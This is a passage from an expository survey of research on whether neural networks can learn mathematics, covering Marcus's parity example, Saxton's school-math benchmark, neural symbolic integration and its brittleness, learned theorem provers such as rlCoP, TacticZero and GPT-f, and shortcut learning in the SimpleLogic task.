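The result also depends on how the network represents a number. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind*, describes a network with one input unit that holds the whole number and one output unit that multiplies it by a weight. Training on 2 → 2 moves the weight to 1, after which the network copies every number, odd or even. It can only apply one rule to every input, so it could never learn arbitrary pairings such as the names and numbers in a telephone directory.

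Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, reproduced the failure with five-digit numbers and found four ways to fix it. One was to apply the same small set of weights at each position along the digits, so that whatever the network learns at one position holds at all of them. This reduced the mean squared error on odd numbers from 0.99 to less than 0.0001. Marcus's diagnosis, that the network fails because its units are trained separately, seems right. Nothing in the even numbers shows that the last digit behaves like the others, so that information has to come from the network's design, and in all four fixes a person put it there. The Transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, also applies the same weights at every position, so Marcus's argument does not apply to it directly. It can still learn from such data that the last digit is always 0,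 because it also receives information about position.

### The connectionist reply

Connectionists questioned whether people have the ability that the critics wanted to explain. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (Lampinen, 2026) traces this reply to the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes of 1986, which set out the network approach to the mind. According to these volumes, people are naturally good at seeing patterns but not at logic, so they write symbols on paper to break a long problem into steps that are each easy to see. Few people can work out 47 × 36 in their heads, but anyone who has learned the written method needs only single-digit products and some addition. With practice, people can do part of this without paper.

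Lampinen restates the position for the age of language models. He argues that people are not born able to manipulate symbols by formal rules, but learn to do so with effort and remain unreliable at it. In his first published experiment, participants worked through examples of cyclic groups, a kind of clock arithmetic, then answered formal questions about these groups in general. They scored close to chance. Professional mathematicians also publish false proofs, which would be surprising if human reasoning followed a system that guaranteed correct steps. Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, cite experiments in which adults combined familiar elements correctly in only 70 to 90 per cent of new cases, even in fairly simple domains.

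Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated some of this. They agreed that people can barely follow "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but blamed limits of memory, since people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". They also pointed out that people do better with more time or with pencil and paper, and took this as a sign that people already have the rules and are held back only by memory. Lampinen also appeals to pencil and paper, but in his view much of the rule-following happens on the page.

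Some evidence from infants favours the critics. *Relations between Variables* describes an experiment in which seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to patterns such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". When they then heard new syllables, they looked longer towards a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than towards the familiar "wo fe wo". They had evidently learned something more general than the particular sounds, and without instruction. But noticing a repeated syllable is much simpler than algebra, which takes children years of teaching. Lampinen's account seems better for mathematics, and it weakens the contrast that DeepMind's researchers drew in 2019, because if people learn to follow symbolic rules from years of worked examples, they too depend on human data.

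### Two million questions of each type

Saxton and colleagues tested how well general-purpose networks, with no mathematical knowledge in their design, could do school mathematics. Their program has a module for each type of question, covering algebra, arithmetic, calculus, probability and other topics, and it generated 2 million training questions per module. Most modules choose the answer first and work backwards to a question, because a random pair of equations, for instance, rarely has whole-number solutions. The program also chains modules together, as in a question that applies three functions in turn. The first doubles x and adds 3, the second multiplies the result by −5 and subtracts 8, and the third multiplies by 7 and subtracts 4. Working step by step gives −10x − 23 after the second function and −70x − 165 after the third. The networks had to produce the final expression directly,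 one character at a time, and scored only if every character was right.

There were two sets of tests. The interpolation tests used questions of the same difficulty as the training questions, and the program guaranteed that at most 2 per cent of them had occurred in training. The extrapolation tests used questions with larger numbers, more numbers or more chained functions than any training question had.

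| Network | Weights | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple LSTM | 18 million | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| LSTM with attention | 26 million | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Transformer | 30 million | 0.76 | 0.50 |

An LSTM is a network that reads one character after another and carries a memory forward. A Transformer lets every position in the text draw on every other position, and passes them all through a fixed stack of layers. Each score is the share of correct answers, averaged over modules. Only some types of question have an extrapolation test, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.50 only roughly measures how much accuracy drops on the harder versions.

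All the networks were nearly perfect at rounding and at naming the digit in a given place, and comparing numbers was also easy for them. Factorisation was among the hardest tasks. For 235,232,673, the Transformer gave the plausible-looking factors 3, 11, 13, 19, 23 and 1,487, but their product is 278,772,351. The correct factors are 3, 13, 19 and 317,453.

Saxton and colleagues also gave the Transformer 40 questions from exams for 16-year-olds in Britain, leaving out those with graphs or figures. It got 14 right, equivalent to a grade E. It solved the simultaneous equations 5x + 2y = 11 and 4x − 3y = 18, but factorised y² − 10y + 16 as (y − 2)(y + 4) instead of (y − 2)(y − 8).

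### Why the researchers suspected shallow tricks

The Transformer scored 90 per cent or more on adding and subtracting several numbers, and on multiplying and dividing them. It scored about 50 per cent when a question mixed all four operations with brackets. The answers had the same range of sizes in all three types of question, so larger answers do not explain the lower score.

The difference is in which calculations can be done at the same time. In 3 + 4 − 10 + 6, each number contributes separately to the total, so a network can process them all at once. In (3 + 4) × (10 − 2 × 3), both brackets have to be evaluated, giving 7 and 4, before the final multiplication. The Transformer had similar trouble with evaluating polynomials and composing functions, which also require intermediate values. Saxton and colleagues inferred that the networks had learned "relatively shallow tricks" that give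 good answers on many modules, and were not carrying out algebraic procedures.

Other errors suggested the same thing. Both the LSTM and the Transformer gave the right answer when adding as many as six ones, but answered 6 for seven ones. Yet they could add these seven numbers: −34, 53, −936, −297, 162, −242 and −128. The researchers had no good explanation, but guessed that the networks add numbers in groups and use the differences between the numbers to keep the groups apart, which fails when all the numbers are the same. When tested beyond their training range, the networks could handle larger numbers but failed completely at adding more of them. One trained Transformer answered 68 to "Calculate 17 * 4." but 69 to the same question without the full stop.

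The Transformer had a fixed number of layers and nowhere to write intermediate results. A person who had to answer at a glance would also do worse once brackets were added, even if they knew what brackets mean. The drop to 50 per cent may therefore reflect too few steps to apply a rule as much as ignorance of the rule. In support of this reading, the LSTM with attention improved when the researchers let it run for up to 16 extra steps before it began its answer. The errors with the seven ones and the missing full stop are harder to explain this way. Adding seven ones takes no more steps than adding seven large numbers, and a network that had learned addition as a rule would do both equally well.

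### Symbolic integration

In the same year, two researchers at Facebook obtained a much better result on integration, which looks like a harder task. Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f. Differentiation is mechanical, since a short list of rules covers every combination of the usual functions. Integration has useful techniques, but none is sure to work, and the full description of the standard algorithm takes more than 100 pages.

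In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) used differentiation, which is easier than integration, to create integration problems with known solutions. Their backward method generates a random function F, differentiates it to get f, and stores f as the problem and F as its solution. For example, the derivative of x sin x is sin x + x cos x, so x sin x is a correct answer to the problem "integrate sin x + x cos x". The method produced 40 million pairs. Apart from the choice of functions and the differentiation rules, it uses nothing that people have written, so this is close to learning mathematics from formal rules, although the network saw only the results of a program applying those rules.

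The backward method rarely produces short problems with long solutions. The integral of x³ sin x has 15 operators, and a random generator is very unlikely to hit on it. Lample and Charton therefore added 20 million pairs from integration by parts. If F and G have derivatives f and g, then

∫Fg = FG − ∫fG,

so a known integral of fG gives the integral of Fg. Taking F = x and G = sin x, the known integral of sin x gives ∫x cos x = x sin x + cos x. A further 20 million pairs came from a forward method, in which the free program SymPy integrated random functions and Lample and Charton discarded those it could not do.

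They wrote each expression as a string of symbols and trained a Transformer to translate problems into solutions, as if from one language into another. The network could propose several candidates, and SymPy checked them, in the case of integrals by differentiating. A problem counted as solved if any candidate was right. On 500 test problems of each kind, the percentages solved were:

| | Integration | First-order differential equations | Second-order differential equations |
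|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica, 30 seconds | 84.0 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Network, 1 candidate | 98.4 | 81.2 | 40.8 |
| Network, 50 candidates | 99.6 | 97.0 | 81.0 |

Two other commercial programs, Maple and Matlab, solved 67.4 and 65.2 per cent of the integrals. The network usually needed less than a second. But on second-order equations, it beat Mathematica only when it could make many attempts and a conventional program picked out the correct one.

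A network trained only on functions that SymPy could integrate also integrated some that SymPy could not, so it had not simply copied its sources. One such function was x²(tan² x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1, whose integral is x² tan x + x. For one differential equation, the network's ten best candidate solutions were all correct but written differently, although nobody had trained it to recognise equivalent expressions.

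### Davis's objections and the brittleness tests

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed the work within weeks in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (2019). He called it an impressive accomplishment as far as it went, but objected that the network could handle only "a quite limited subset" of the problems that Mathematica deals with. For instance, every training problem had a solution in terms of the usual functions, so the network had no way to learn that some functions, such as exp(x²), have no such integral. He also compared the network to "the worst possible student in a calculus class". *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations* (2020) quotes this remark and interprets it to mean that the network can work with the symbols only through endless repetition, without understanding what they represent.

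The comparison with Mathematica also used only integrals from the backward method, which had supplied half the training pairs for integration. This matters because, in Lample and Charton's own tests, a network trained only on backward pairs solved 99.7 per cent of new backward problems but 27.5 per cent of forward ones, and it failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. Backward problems average about 70 symbols and their solutions about 21, whereas forward problems average 19 and their solutions 50. According to Lample and Charton, the backward network had learned that integration tends to shorten expressions, a statistical shortcut that is true of nearly all its training data but false in general. Training on all three kinds of pair raised the score on forward problems to 94.3 per cent.

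Mathematica's score depends just as heavily on the test. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) combined eight networks and reported 99.79 per cent on its own test. Mathematica scored 98.30 per cent on that test but 84.0 per cent on Lample and Charton's problems, so most of its apparent weakness came from the choice of problems and the time limit.

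The most thorough examination of the network itself came two years later. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, took the version that had trained on all three kinds of pair and gave it easy problems with whole-number coefficients up to 100, a range that its training had covered. They counted how often its first answer was wrong, and how often all of its 50 best candidates were:

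| Function to integrate | First answer wrong | All 50 candidates wrong |
|---|---|---|
| k₁x | 0% | 0% |
| k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0% | 0% |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5% | 0% |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | 30.3% | 15.4% |

The network integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly, but for 17 cos(83x) it gave (1/17) sin(83x), where the coefficient should be 17/83. It could integrate 26x⁴² but not 53x⁴² or 88x⁴². When Welleck and colleagues took problems it had solved and multiplied the function by a constant, its first answer was wrong in 16.3 per cent of cases. It integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but not their sum, even though the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted gaps of this kind.

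They also wrote a search program that keeps altering problems until the network fails. It found failures on plain constants, such as −136. The integral of −136 is −136x, but the network gave x² − x(x + 130) + 2x, which simplifies to −128x. These failures show that the network had not learned the simplest rule of integration, which is that any constant k integrates to kx. Because the program looks for failures, they don't show how common such errors are.

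Many of the errors in the table are in arithmetic. In the cosine example, the network produced the right kind of function but divided the coefficients incorrectly. It did well where it only had to copy the coefficients into a template, as with logarithms, or always divide by 2, as with k₁x. So it had learned much of the form of calculus but far less of the arithmetic, which fits what Saxton and colleagues had found. For k₁x⁴², the right answer was always among the 50 candidates, so checking each one by differentiation would have removed every error.

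### What written steps and larger models have changed

The networks of 2019 were small, had no pretraining on general text, and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All three conditions have since changed, so the scores above apply to the methods of that time.

Written steps help with the same difficulties that separated the easy modules from the hard ones in 2019. A model that writes "3 + 4 = 7", "2 × 3 = 6", "10 − 6 = 4" and "7 × 4 = 28" does only one operation at a time and can look back at the earlier values. It can add seven ones by keeping a running total. In an early case reported by Santoro and colleagues, a pretrained language model with a virtual notepad reached 80 per cent on new long division problems after training on 200 detailed demonstrations. Transformers have difficulty learning division from questions and answers alone, even with millions of examples.

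Size alone helped less on these tasks. Lample and Charton found that larger networks did not improve their results, and Welleck and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which even very large models generalised poorly on symbolic problems. Larger models do learn more from the same amount of data, as Santoro and colleagues note, but the model in the division experiment had both pretraining and a notepad, so its success cannot be credited to either one alone. In 2025, several language models with both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are much harder than the school exam questions on which the 2019 Transformer got an E. Researchers have found that language models can fail when someone alters a familiar school problem, and that some small networks do learn exact algorithms.

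Lampinen regards this as the outcome the connectionists expected, because the model uses written symbols as a tool, as a person does, but chooses the next step using patterns it has learned. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the model and its notepad together make up a symbol system, and that the model became reliable only once it had the notepad. Both descriptions fit the division experiment. Under either, the model did not work out the procedure from the laws of arithmetic, because the 200 demonstrations spelled out long division, a method people had devised.

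## 2018 to 2021: theorem provers trained without human proofs, and what human text added

A theorem prover has to produce a proof, which a proof checker can test, whereas the networks of 2019 produced only an answer. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups used proof checking to train provers by trial and error, without human proofs. In the same period, OpenAI showed that a prover trained on human proofs did much better if it was first pretrained on text from the web, and most later work used that approach.

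### Goals, tactics and premises

People usually write formal proofs in a proof assistant, a program that combines a proof checker with commands for building proofs. They work backwards from the statement they want to prove, which is the first open goal. A tactic is a command that replaces a goal with other goals, such that proving all of them proves the original. Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, give the example of proving that x + 0 = x for every natural number x in the proof assistant HOL Light:

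1. The only open goal is the statement itself.
2. A tactic applies the theorem of induction. Two goals replace the first one: "0 + 0 = 0" and "if x + 0 = x, then (x + 1) + 0 = x + 1".
3. An arithmetic tactic proves "0 + 0 = 0" and leaves no new goal.
4. The same tactic proves the other goal. No goals remain open, so the proof is complete.

The theorem of induction is a premise here, an already proved theorem that a tactic uses. There are few tactics to choose from, but an average of about 10,000 possible premises at each step.

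In a learned prover, a network scores the tactics and premises for an open goal, a search program tries those with the highest scores, and the proof assistant carries out each step or rejects it. A bad score wastes time but cannot lead to a false theorem. Every finished proof yields training examples that pair a goal with the tactic and premises that worked on it. These examples come from human-written proofs in imitation learning, and from the prover's own successful searches when it learns by practice.

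### rlCoP

Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, built rlCoP on top of a very small prover that adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and tries to derive a contradiction. Without guidance, the prover picks steps at random and may never stop. For example, given P(0), "if P(x) then P(x + 1)" and "not P(0)", it can find the contradiction immediately, but it can also keep deriving P(1), P(2), P(3) and so on forever.

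rlCoP explores steps by trial, much as AlphaZero explores moves. At each position it next tries the step with the highest value of

w/n + c × p × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the search has tried the step, w is the total reward from those trials, N is the number of visits to the position, p is the probability that a learned guide gives the step, and c is 2. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. A step with a reward of 10 from 50 trials and p = 0.1 scores about 0.26. A step with no reward from 4 trials but p = 0.3 scores about 0.64, so the search tries that one next.

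After attempting all the training problems, the program fits two predictors to the record of its searches. One estimates p from how often the search chose each step, and the other estimates how likely a position is to lead to a proof. The next round of attempts uses both predictors.

The problems came from Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics. Kaliszyk and colleagues took 32,524 that other automatic provers had already solved and kept 3,252 of them for testing. Each prover could make 200,000 steps per problem:

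| Prover | Test problems proved |
|---|---|
| Random steps | 431 |
| Search without learning | 804 |
| mlCoP, a conventional version of the same prover | 1,143 |
| rlCoP after five rounds of training | 1,624 |

rlCoP proved 42 per cent more than mlCoP with the same number of steps, although each of its steps took about four times as long. Kaliszyk and colleagues compared it only with provers that do not learn, so the experiment leaves open how it would have done against imitation. It also says little about neural networks. The predictors were collections of decision trees, and the researchers engineered their inputs by hand, including the number of open goals, the size of the formulas and short sequences of neighbouring symbols. They briefly tried deep networks, which did not seem to do significantly better.

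### The HOL Light prover

Bansal and colleagues used a neural network and compared learning by practice with learning by imitating human proofs. They gave their prover 10,214 theorems from HOL Light's library, in topology, calculus, measure theory and other fields, without the human proofs. Many copies of the prover worked on these theorems while the network was training, and each new proof became training data. At first the prover stalled, because an untrained network picks premises almost at random from thousands and so found few proofs to learn from.

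Their remedy was to add premises that shared rare symbols with the goal. A standard formula from document search gives each symbol the weight log(N/n), where N is the number of theorems and n is the number that contain the symbol. A symbol found in 10 of 10,000 theorems gets a weight of about 6.9, and one found in all of them gets 0. Many of the added premises are useless, but tactics usually still work with a few extra. After each proof, the program removes premises one at a time and reruns the step. The network then learns to rank the premises the proof needed above those it did not.

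The table gives the percentage of 3,225 new theorems that the prover could prove after training:

| Training | Without the lookup | With the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 49.95 | not tested |
| Practice only | 7.0 | 56.3 |
| Practice and human proofs | 59.5 | 59.9 |

Practice with the lookup beat pure imitation, but it also used over 25 years of processor time, while the imitation method ran no prover during training. The comparison between the last two rows is fairer. Human proofs added 52.5 percentage points without the lookup and only 3.6 with it. They mainly helped the prover get started, and the lookup's hand-built formula, which contains no mathematical knowledge, could mostly replace them for that purpose.

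The network's choices of premises also helped. When the lookup chose every premise and the network chose only the tactics, the prover proved 43 per cent of the theorems at some point during training, compared with 64 per cent when the network also chose premises.

### TacticZero

In *TacticZero*, Wu, Norrish and colleagues (2021) also trained a network to decide when to give up on a line of proof. For example, a first tactic might turn the goal "if p and q, then p and q", where p and q are statements, into two goals, one for p and one for q. Splitting the goal for p into the cases "p is true" and "p is false" creates more work, whereas a simplification tactic would have proved it directly. TacticZero records the earlier sets of open goals, so it can return to the position before the case split.

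The network learns by reinforcement learning in the proof assistant HOL4, with at most 50 steps per attempt. It receives a reward of 5 for a proof, or 15 if it has rarely proved the theorem before, and −5 for a failed attempt. During an attempt, it also receives 0.2 for closing a goal, 0.1 for producing new goals, and −0.1 for any other step. If the network fails on a theorem it once proved, the program takes it through one of its earlier proofs again.

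TacticZero proved 132 of 268 test theorems. Three conventional provers, E, Vampire and Z3, proved 112 between them. With the same learned tactics but an ordinary search, TacticZero proved at most 116, so most of the result came from choosing good tactics and the rest from learning when to backtrack.

There was no direct comparison between TacticZero and a system that imitated human proofs. The closest system was TacticToe (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2018), which was trained on human HOL4 proofs and re-proved 39 per cent of 7,902 theorems. TacticZero's 49 per cent is not comparable with this figure, because Wu and colleagues chose only theorems they knew could be proved with its nine permitted tactics. They also set the list of tactics and the rewards by hand. The part of the network that turns formulas into numbers was first trained on 4,360 definitions and theorems from the HOL4 library.

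### Practising on human statements

All three provers practised on statements that people had written. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about rlCoP and TacticZero, then describes a system that also invents its own statements.

This helps a lot because it keeps the prover away from pointless formulas, which make up most of what is provable. The order of a library also helps. The HOL Light prover could use earlier theorems in the library as premises, and these included many intermediate results that people had already found and that help prove harder theorems. For rlCoP and TacticZero, the researchers had also removed problems that the provers might not have been able to solve.

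### Theorems made by machine

Aygün, Ahmed and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) tried to do without human statements as well. In *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems*, they generated theorems with resolution, a rule that combines two statements when one affirms something the other denies. From "X is not human or X is mortal" and "Socrates is human", it derives "Socrates is mortal". Their generator starts from the axioms of a field such as geometry or group theory, applies resolution ten times with random choices, and keeps the last result. Each step uses the result of the step before. The last result is a theorem because it follows from the axioms.

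They made 25,000 training theorems for each of ten sets of axioms and ran a simple, untrained prover on them. For each proof it found, they recorded which of the statements derived during the search had ended up in the proof. A network learned to predict this, and its prediction p then guided the prover, which always picks the available statement with the lowest cost:

cost = (1 − p) + size/16.

A statement of size 8 with p = 0.9 scores 0.6, and one of size 4 with p = 0.2 scores 1.05. The prover takes the statement with the lower score first, so it starts with the longer but more promising one.

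The test was 606 theorems written by people. The untrained prover solved 255, and the best trained version solved 326. Aygün and colleagues also trained networks on the human problems. The best of these solved 45 problems that the untrained prover could not, compared with 77 for the network trained on generated theorems. But the networks trained on human problems had examples only from the 255 the untrained prover had solved, so the comparison mostly shows that training on many random theorems is better than training on very few human ones.

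In *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data*, Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues (2021) adjusted the generator to prefer shorter statements and let the prover keep training on its own new proofs. The prover then solved 72 per cent of the same human problems, up from 42 per cent. This is the best evidence from the period that a network can learn mathematics from axioms and rules, because the training involved no human theorems, proofs or text, and what the network learned carried over to theorems that people cared about. It was still well behind the conventional prover E, which had solved 529 of the 606 problems (87 per cent) in the 2020 tests with its hand-tuned strategies switched on.

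The best network solved nearly all the generated problems in most fields, so it had little left to learn from them. Firoiu and colleagues considered searching for theorems that are short, difficult and varied, but noted that many dull problems fit that description, such as factorising the large numbers used in cryptography. They suggested that a generator could instead learn to prefer theorems that help prove others.

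One way around this is to learn from people which theorems are worth generating. *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (2020) trained a neural theorem generator for the Metamath library, then trained a prover on its output and the human-written proofs. The resulting system proved about 21 per cent of held-out theorems, a record on Metamath that OpenAI passed within months.

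### GPT-f and the gain from pretraining

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained language models called GPT-f on the human-written proofs in the Metamath library. The library had about 38,000 theorems, and their proofs had about 3 million steps. Each step consists of an earlier theorem or axiom and the formulas to substitute for its variables.

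Some of these substitutions are hard to find mechanically. One way to prove 3 + 2 = 5 is to use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal determines that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but B could be anything. The library's proof uses 4 + 1, which leaves 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5 to prove. A language model can generate a candidate for B. GPT-f generates 32 steps for a goal, and the checker discards the invalid ones. The search then continues from the goals reached by the steps to which the model assigned the highest probability.

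Polu and Sutskever then tested what pretraining adds. All the models below trained on the same formal proofs, but some had been through pretraining first. The mathematical mix consisted of equal parts computer code, mathematics papers, and questions and answers from a mathematics website. The figures are percentages of about 1,000 held-out theorems:

| Pretraining | 160 million weights | 700 million weights |
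|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96 | 31.58 |
| Web text | 32.34 | 39.61 |
| Web text, then computer code | 33.61 | 41.55 |
| Web text, then the mathematical mix | 34.79 | 42.56 |

Pretraining added 11 percentage points for the larger model. Ordinary web text, most of which has nothing to do with mathematics, accounted for 8 of them. Pretraining also widened the larger model's lead over the smaller one, from 2.6 points without pretraining to 7.8 with the mathematical mix.

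These results gave researchers a way to train much larger provers, because formal mathematics was scarce but the web had plenty of text. Firoiu and colleagues put the main Lean library at 22 megabytes, about 25,000 times smaller than the training text of the language model GPT-3. The gains from training on web text also seemed to grow with the size of the model. After further training on its own proof searches and with more attempts per theorem, GPT-f proved 56.22 per cent of a final test set. The Metamath community accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs into its library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

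Pretraining on mathematical text also substantially improved a Lean prover in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021), even when the researchers added training data extracted from the formal proofs. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) reports large gains from pretraining as well. *NaturalProofs* (2021) found that training from scratch did not work at all for the related task of finding the theorems that an ordinary written proof refers to. AlphaProof and most other leading provers since then have started from pretrained language models.

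But the GPT-f experiment does not show that a prover needs human text. Every model in it learned from human proofs, and Polu and Sutskever tried practice only with pretrained models. Two rounds of practice raised the larger model from 42.56 to 47.21 per cent, but nobody knows what it would have done for the model without pretraining. In the HOL Light experiment, human proofs helped much less once the prover could practise effectively, and the same might be true of human text.

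### Knowledge, search habits or easier training

Text might help a prover by giving it mathematical knowledge. Poesia and colleagues point out that the theorems in formal benchmarks are already known, and often appear informally in the public text used for training. A prover might also learn search habits from text, such as which kind of step tends to come next in an argument. Or pretraining on text, whatever its subject, might just give the weights a better starting point for any later training.

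Polu and Sutskever guessed that what their models carried over from pretraining was mostly shallow and concerned the form of expressions. They thought some of it went deeper, because the mathematical mix worked better than code alone. For the larger model that difference was one percentage point, or about ten theorems, which is weak evidence. *HyperTree Proof Search* gives somewhat better evidence that content matters, since mathematics papers alone worked better than the same papers mixed with code and web text. Neither result shows whether the models gained knowledge or habits from the text.

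There is stronger evidence that part of the benefit has nothing to do with knowledge. Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *LIME*, pretrained networks on meaningless strings of symbols. They based the exercises on the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, abduction and induction. Each exercise has a rule, such as A\*A+B=C, a case that gives a replacement for each capital letter, such as a for A, b for B and d+e for C, and the result of making the replacements, a\*a+b=d+e. The network gets two of the three and has to produce the third:

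| Exercise | Given | To produce |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result |
| Abduction | Rule and result | Case |
| Induction | Case and result | Rule |

The program chooses the symbols again for each exercise, so the network cannot learn anything about a particular symbol. It has to learn to treat symbols as placeholders, which Marcus's network had failed to do with its last digit. The researchers also discarded the part of the network that represents individual symbols before training the network on real mathematics.

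Two hours of this training on a single graphics processor raised the share of exact answers from 15.8 to 29.8 per cent on a test of predicting the next lemma in Lean proofs, and from 20.4 to 26.9 per cent on a test of filling in missing statements in proofs from the proof assistant Isabelle. The gain on Metamath steps was small, from 67.7 to 69.1 per cent. Pretraining on English-to-German translation took 40 times as much computing and lowered the Isabelle score from 20.4 to 17.2 per cent. So pretraining on natural language does not always help, at least for small networks that start again with a new vocabulary.

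The exercises may not teach reasoning in Peirce's sense. "Deduction" here is only substitution, which turns an axiom template into one of its instances. Wu and colleagues doubt that their networks learn exactly the three abilities, and they got excellent results from another exercise modelled on rewriting formulas. They also measured how well the networks predicted single steps, not complete proofs, so their gains cannot be compared with GPT-f's.

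A follow-up, *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022), supports the idea that pretraining partly just makes later training easier. It describes networks whose starting weights were random numbers with the same average and spread as the weights of a network pretrained on artificial exercises, so nothing else that the exercises had taught remained. These networks still got, on average, 39 per cent of the benefit of pretraining on natural text, which leaves more than half of the benefit unexplained. The tests were on language tasks such as summarising news, so the share could be quite different for theorem proving.

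## 2022 to 2026: small networks trained on rule-generated data

When a language model trained on the web solves a problem, it is hard to tell whether it reasoned or had read a similar problem before. Small artificial tasks avoid this difficulty because the researcher knows the rule behind the data and every training example. Saxton and colleagues had this control in 2019, but they could only infer from patterns of errors that their networks relied on "shallow tricks". From 2022, researchers using simpler tasks wrote down weights that would follow the rule, changed how often different problems occurred in training, and looked inside trained networks for the procedure they used.

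### SimpleLogic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built a task called SimpleLogic. Each problem has some facts, some rules and a query, and the answer is "true" if the facts and rules prove the query and "false" otherwise. A very small example is:

- Facts: B, C
- Rules: if A and B, then D; if B, then E; if B and C, then F

Forward chaining is a simple way to solve such problems. It starts from the facts and applies every rule whose conditions it has already proved. Here B proves E, and B and C together prove F. Nothing proves A, so nothing proves D. The real problems use adjectives instead of letters ("Alice is happy"), but the adjectives' meanings don't affect the answer. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and needs at most six rounds of forward chaining.

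The network was BERT, a small pretrained language model with 12 layers, which had to answer at once without writing any steps. Before training it, Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that solves the task. The first layer reads the problem, and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. In each round, the network tells every rule which of its conditions it has proved so far. These signals are slightly imprecise, at 0.8 to 1 for a proved condition and 0 to 0.2 for an unproved one. Each rule has three conditions, because the construction fills up shorter ones with conditions that are always true. The layer adds the three signals to get s, and computes

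10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If the network has proved all three conditions, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, which marks the rule's conclusion as proved. If any condition is unproved, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. With these weights, BERT solved every problem that needed up to ten rounds. Having too few steps may explain why the networks of 2019 failed at nested arithmetic, but it cannot explain a failure on these problems.

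Zhang and colleagues then tried to get BERT to learn the task from examples, which they generated in two ways. The "rule-first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows from them. The "label-first" method begins by deciding which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules that agree with the decision. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but they produce them with different frequencies. BERT trained on one set or the other, each with 560,000 problems before the researchers set some aside for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of rounds needed:

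| Training problems | Test problems | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The correct procedure is the same in all four rows, so a network that had learned it would do equally well in each. Training BERT on both kinds of problem didn't solve this. It scored 95.6 per cent on six-round problems from the same mixture, but 55.2 per cent when the researchers changed the label-first method slightly so that more queries had several possible proofs.

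### Why logic problems contain shortcuts

The number of rules in a problem is one statistical shortcut. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable, but never the reverse, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rule-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9 per cent of problems with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of problems with 80 rules. A network could get more than 90 per cent of the 80-rule problems right by always answering "true", without reading any of the rules.

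This tendency is a property of logic, not a result of careless data collection. Zhang and colleagues found it both in the label-first data and in problems sampled uniformly from all those possible. But the exact relationship differs between methods of generating problems, which explains why a network that relies on it fails when the method changes.

To check whether BERT used this shortcut, they generated extra problems and discarded some until the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in problems with up to 80 rules. BERT trained on the original rule-first data scored 95.5 per cent on six-round problems from that data but 88.3 per cent on balanced ones, so it had been using the number of rules. Training on the balanced data raised BERT's score on six-round label-first problems from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent. BERT was still far from having learned the rule, presumably because other shortcuts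 remained.

There are many other shortcuts. More facts make the answer "true" more likely, and rules with more conditions make it less likely because they are harder to satisfy. Removing several shortcuts together soon requires generating far more problems. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature are true, where p is more than half. Balancing them means keeping all the false ones and an equal number of true ones. Only a fraction 2(1 − p) remains, so the researcher has to generate 1/[2(1 − p)] times as many problems. For rule-first problems with 15 facts, p is about 0.91 and the factor is 5.5. If the average length of the rules is also in a certain narrow range, p rises to 0.975 and the factor to 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, p is 0.991 and the factor is 56.

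Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can feasibly remove all the shortcuts from the data, and that learning to reason from data is therefore difficult. They make a good case that the shortcuts will remain, but this doesn't mean every network will rely on them. Training could in principle still lead a network to the correct procedure, because that procedure avoids the errors the shortcuts produce.

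### Grokking modular addition

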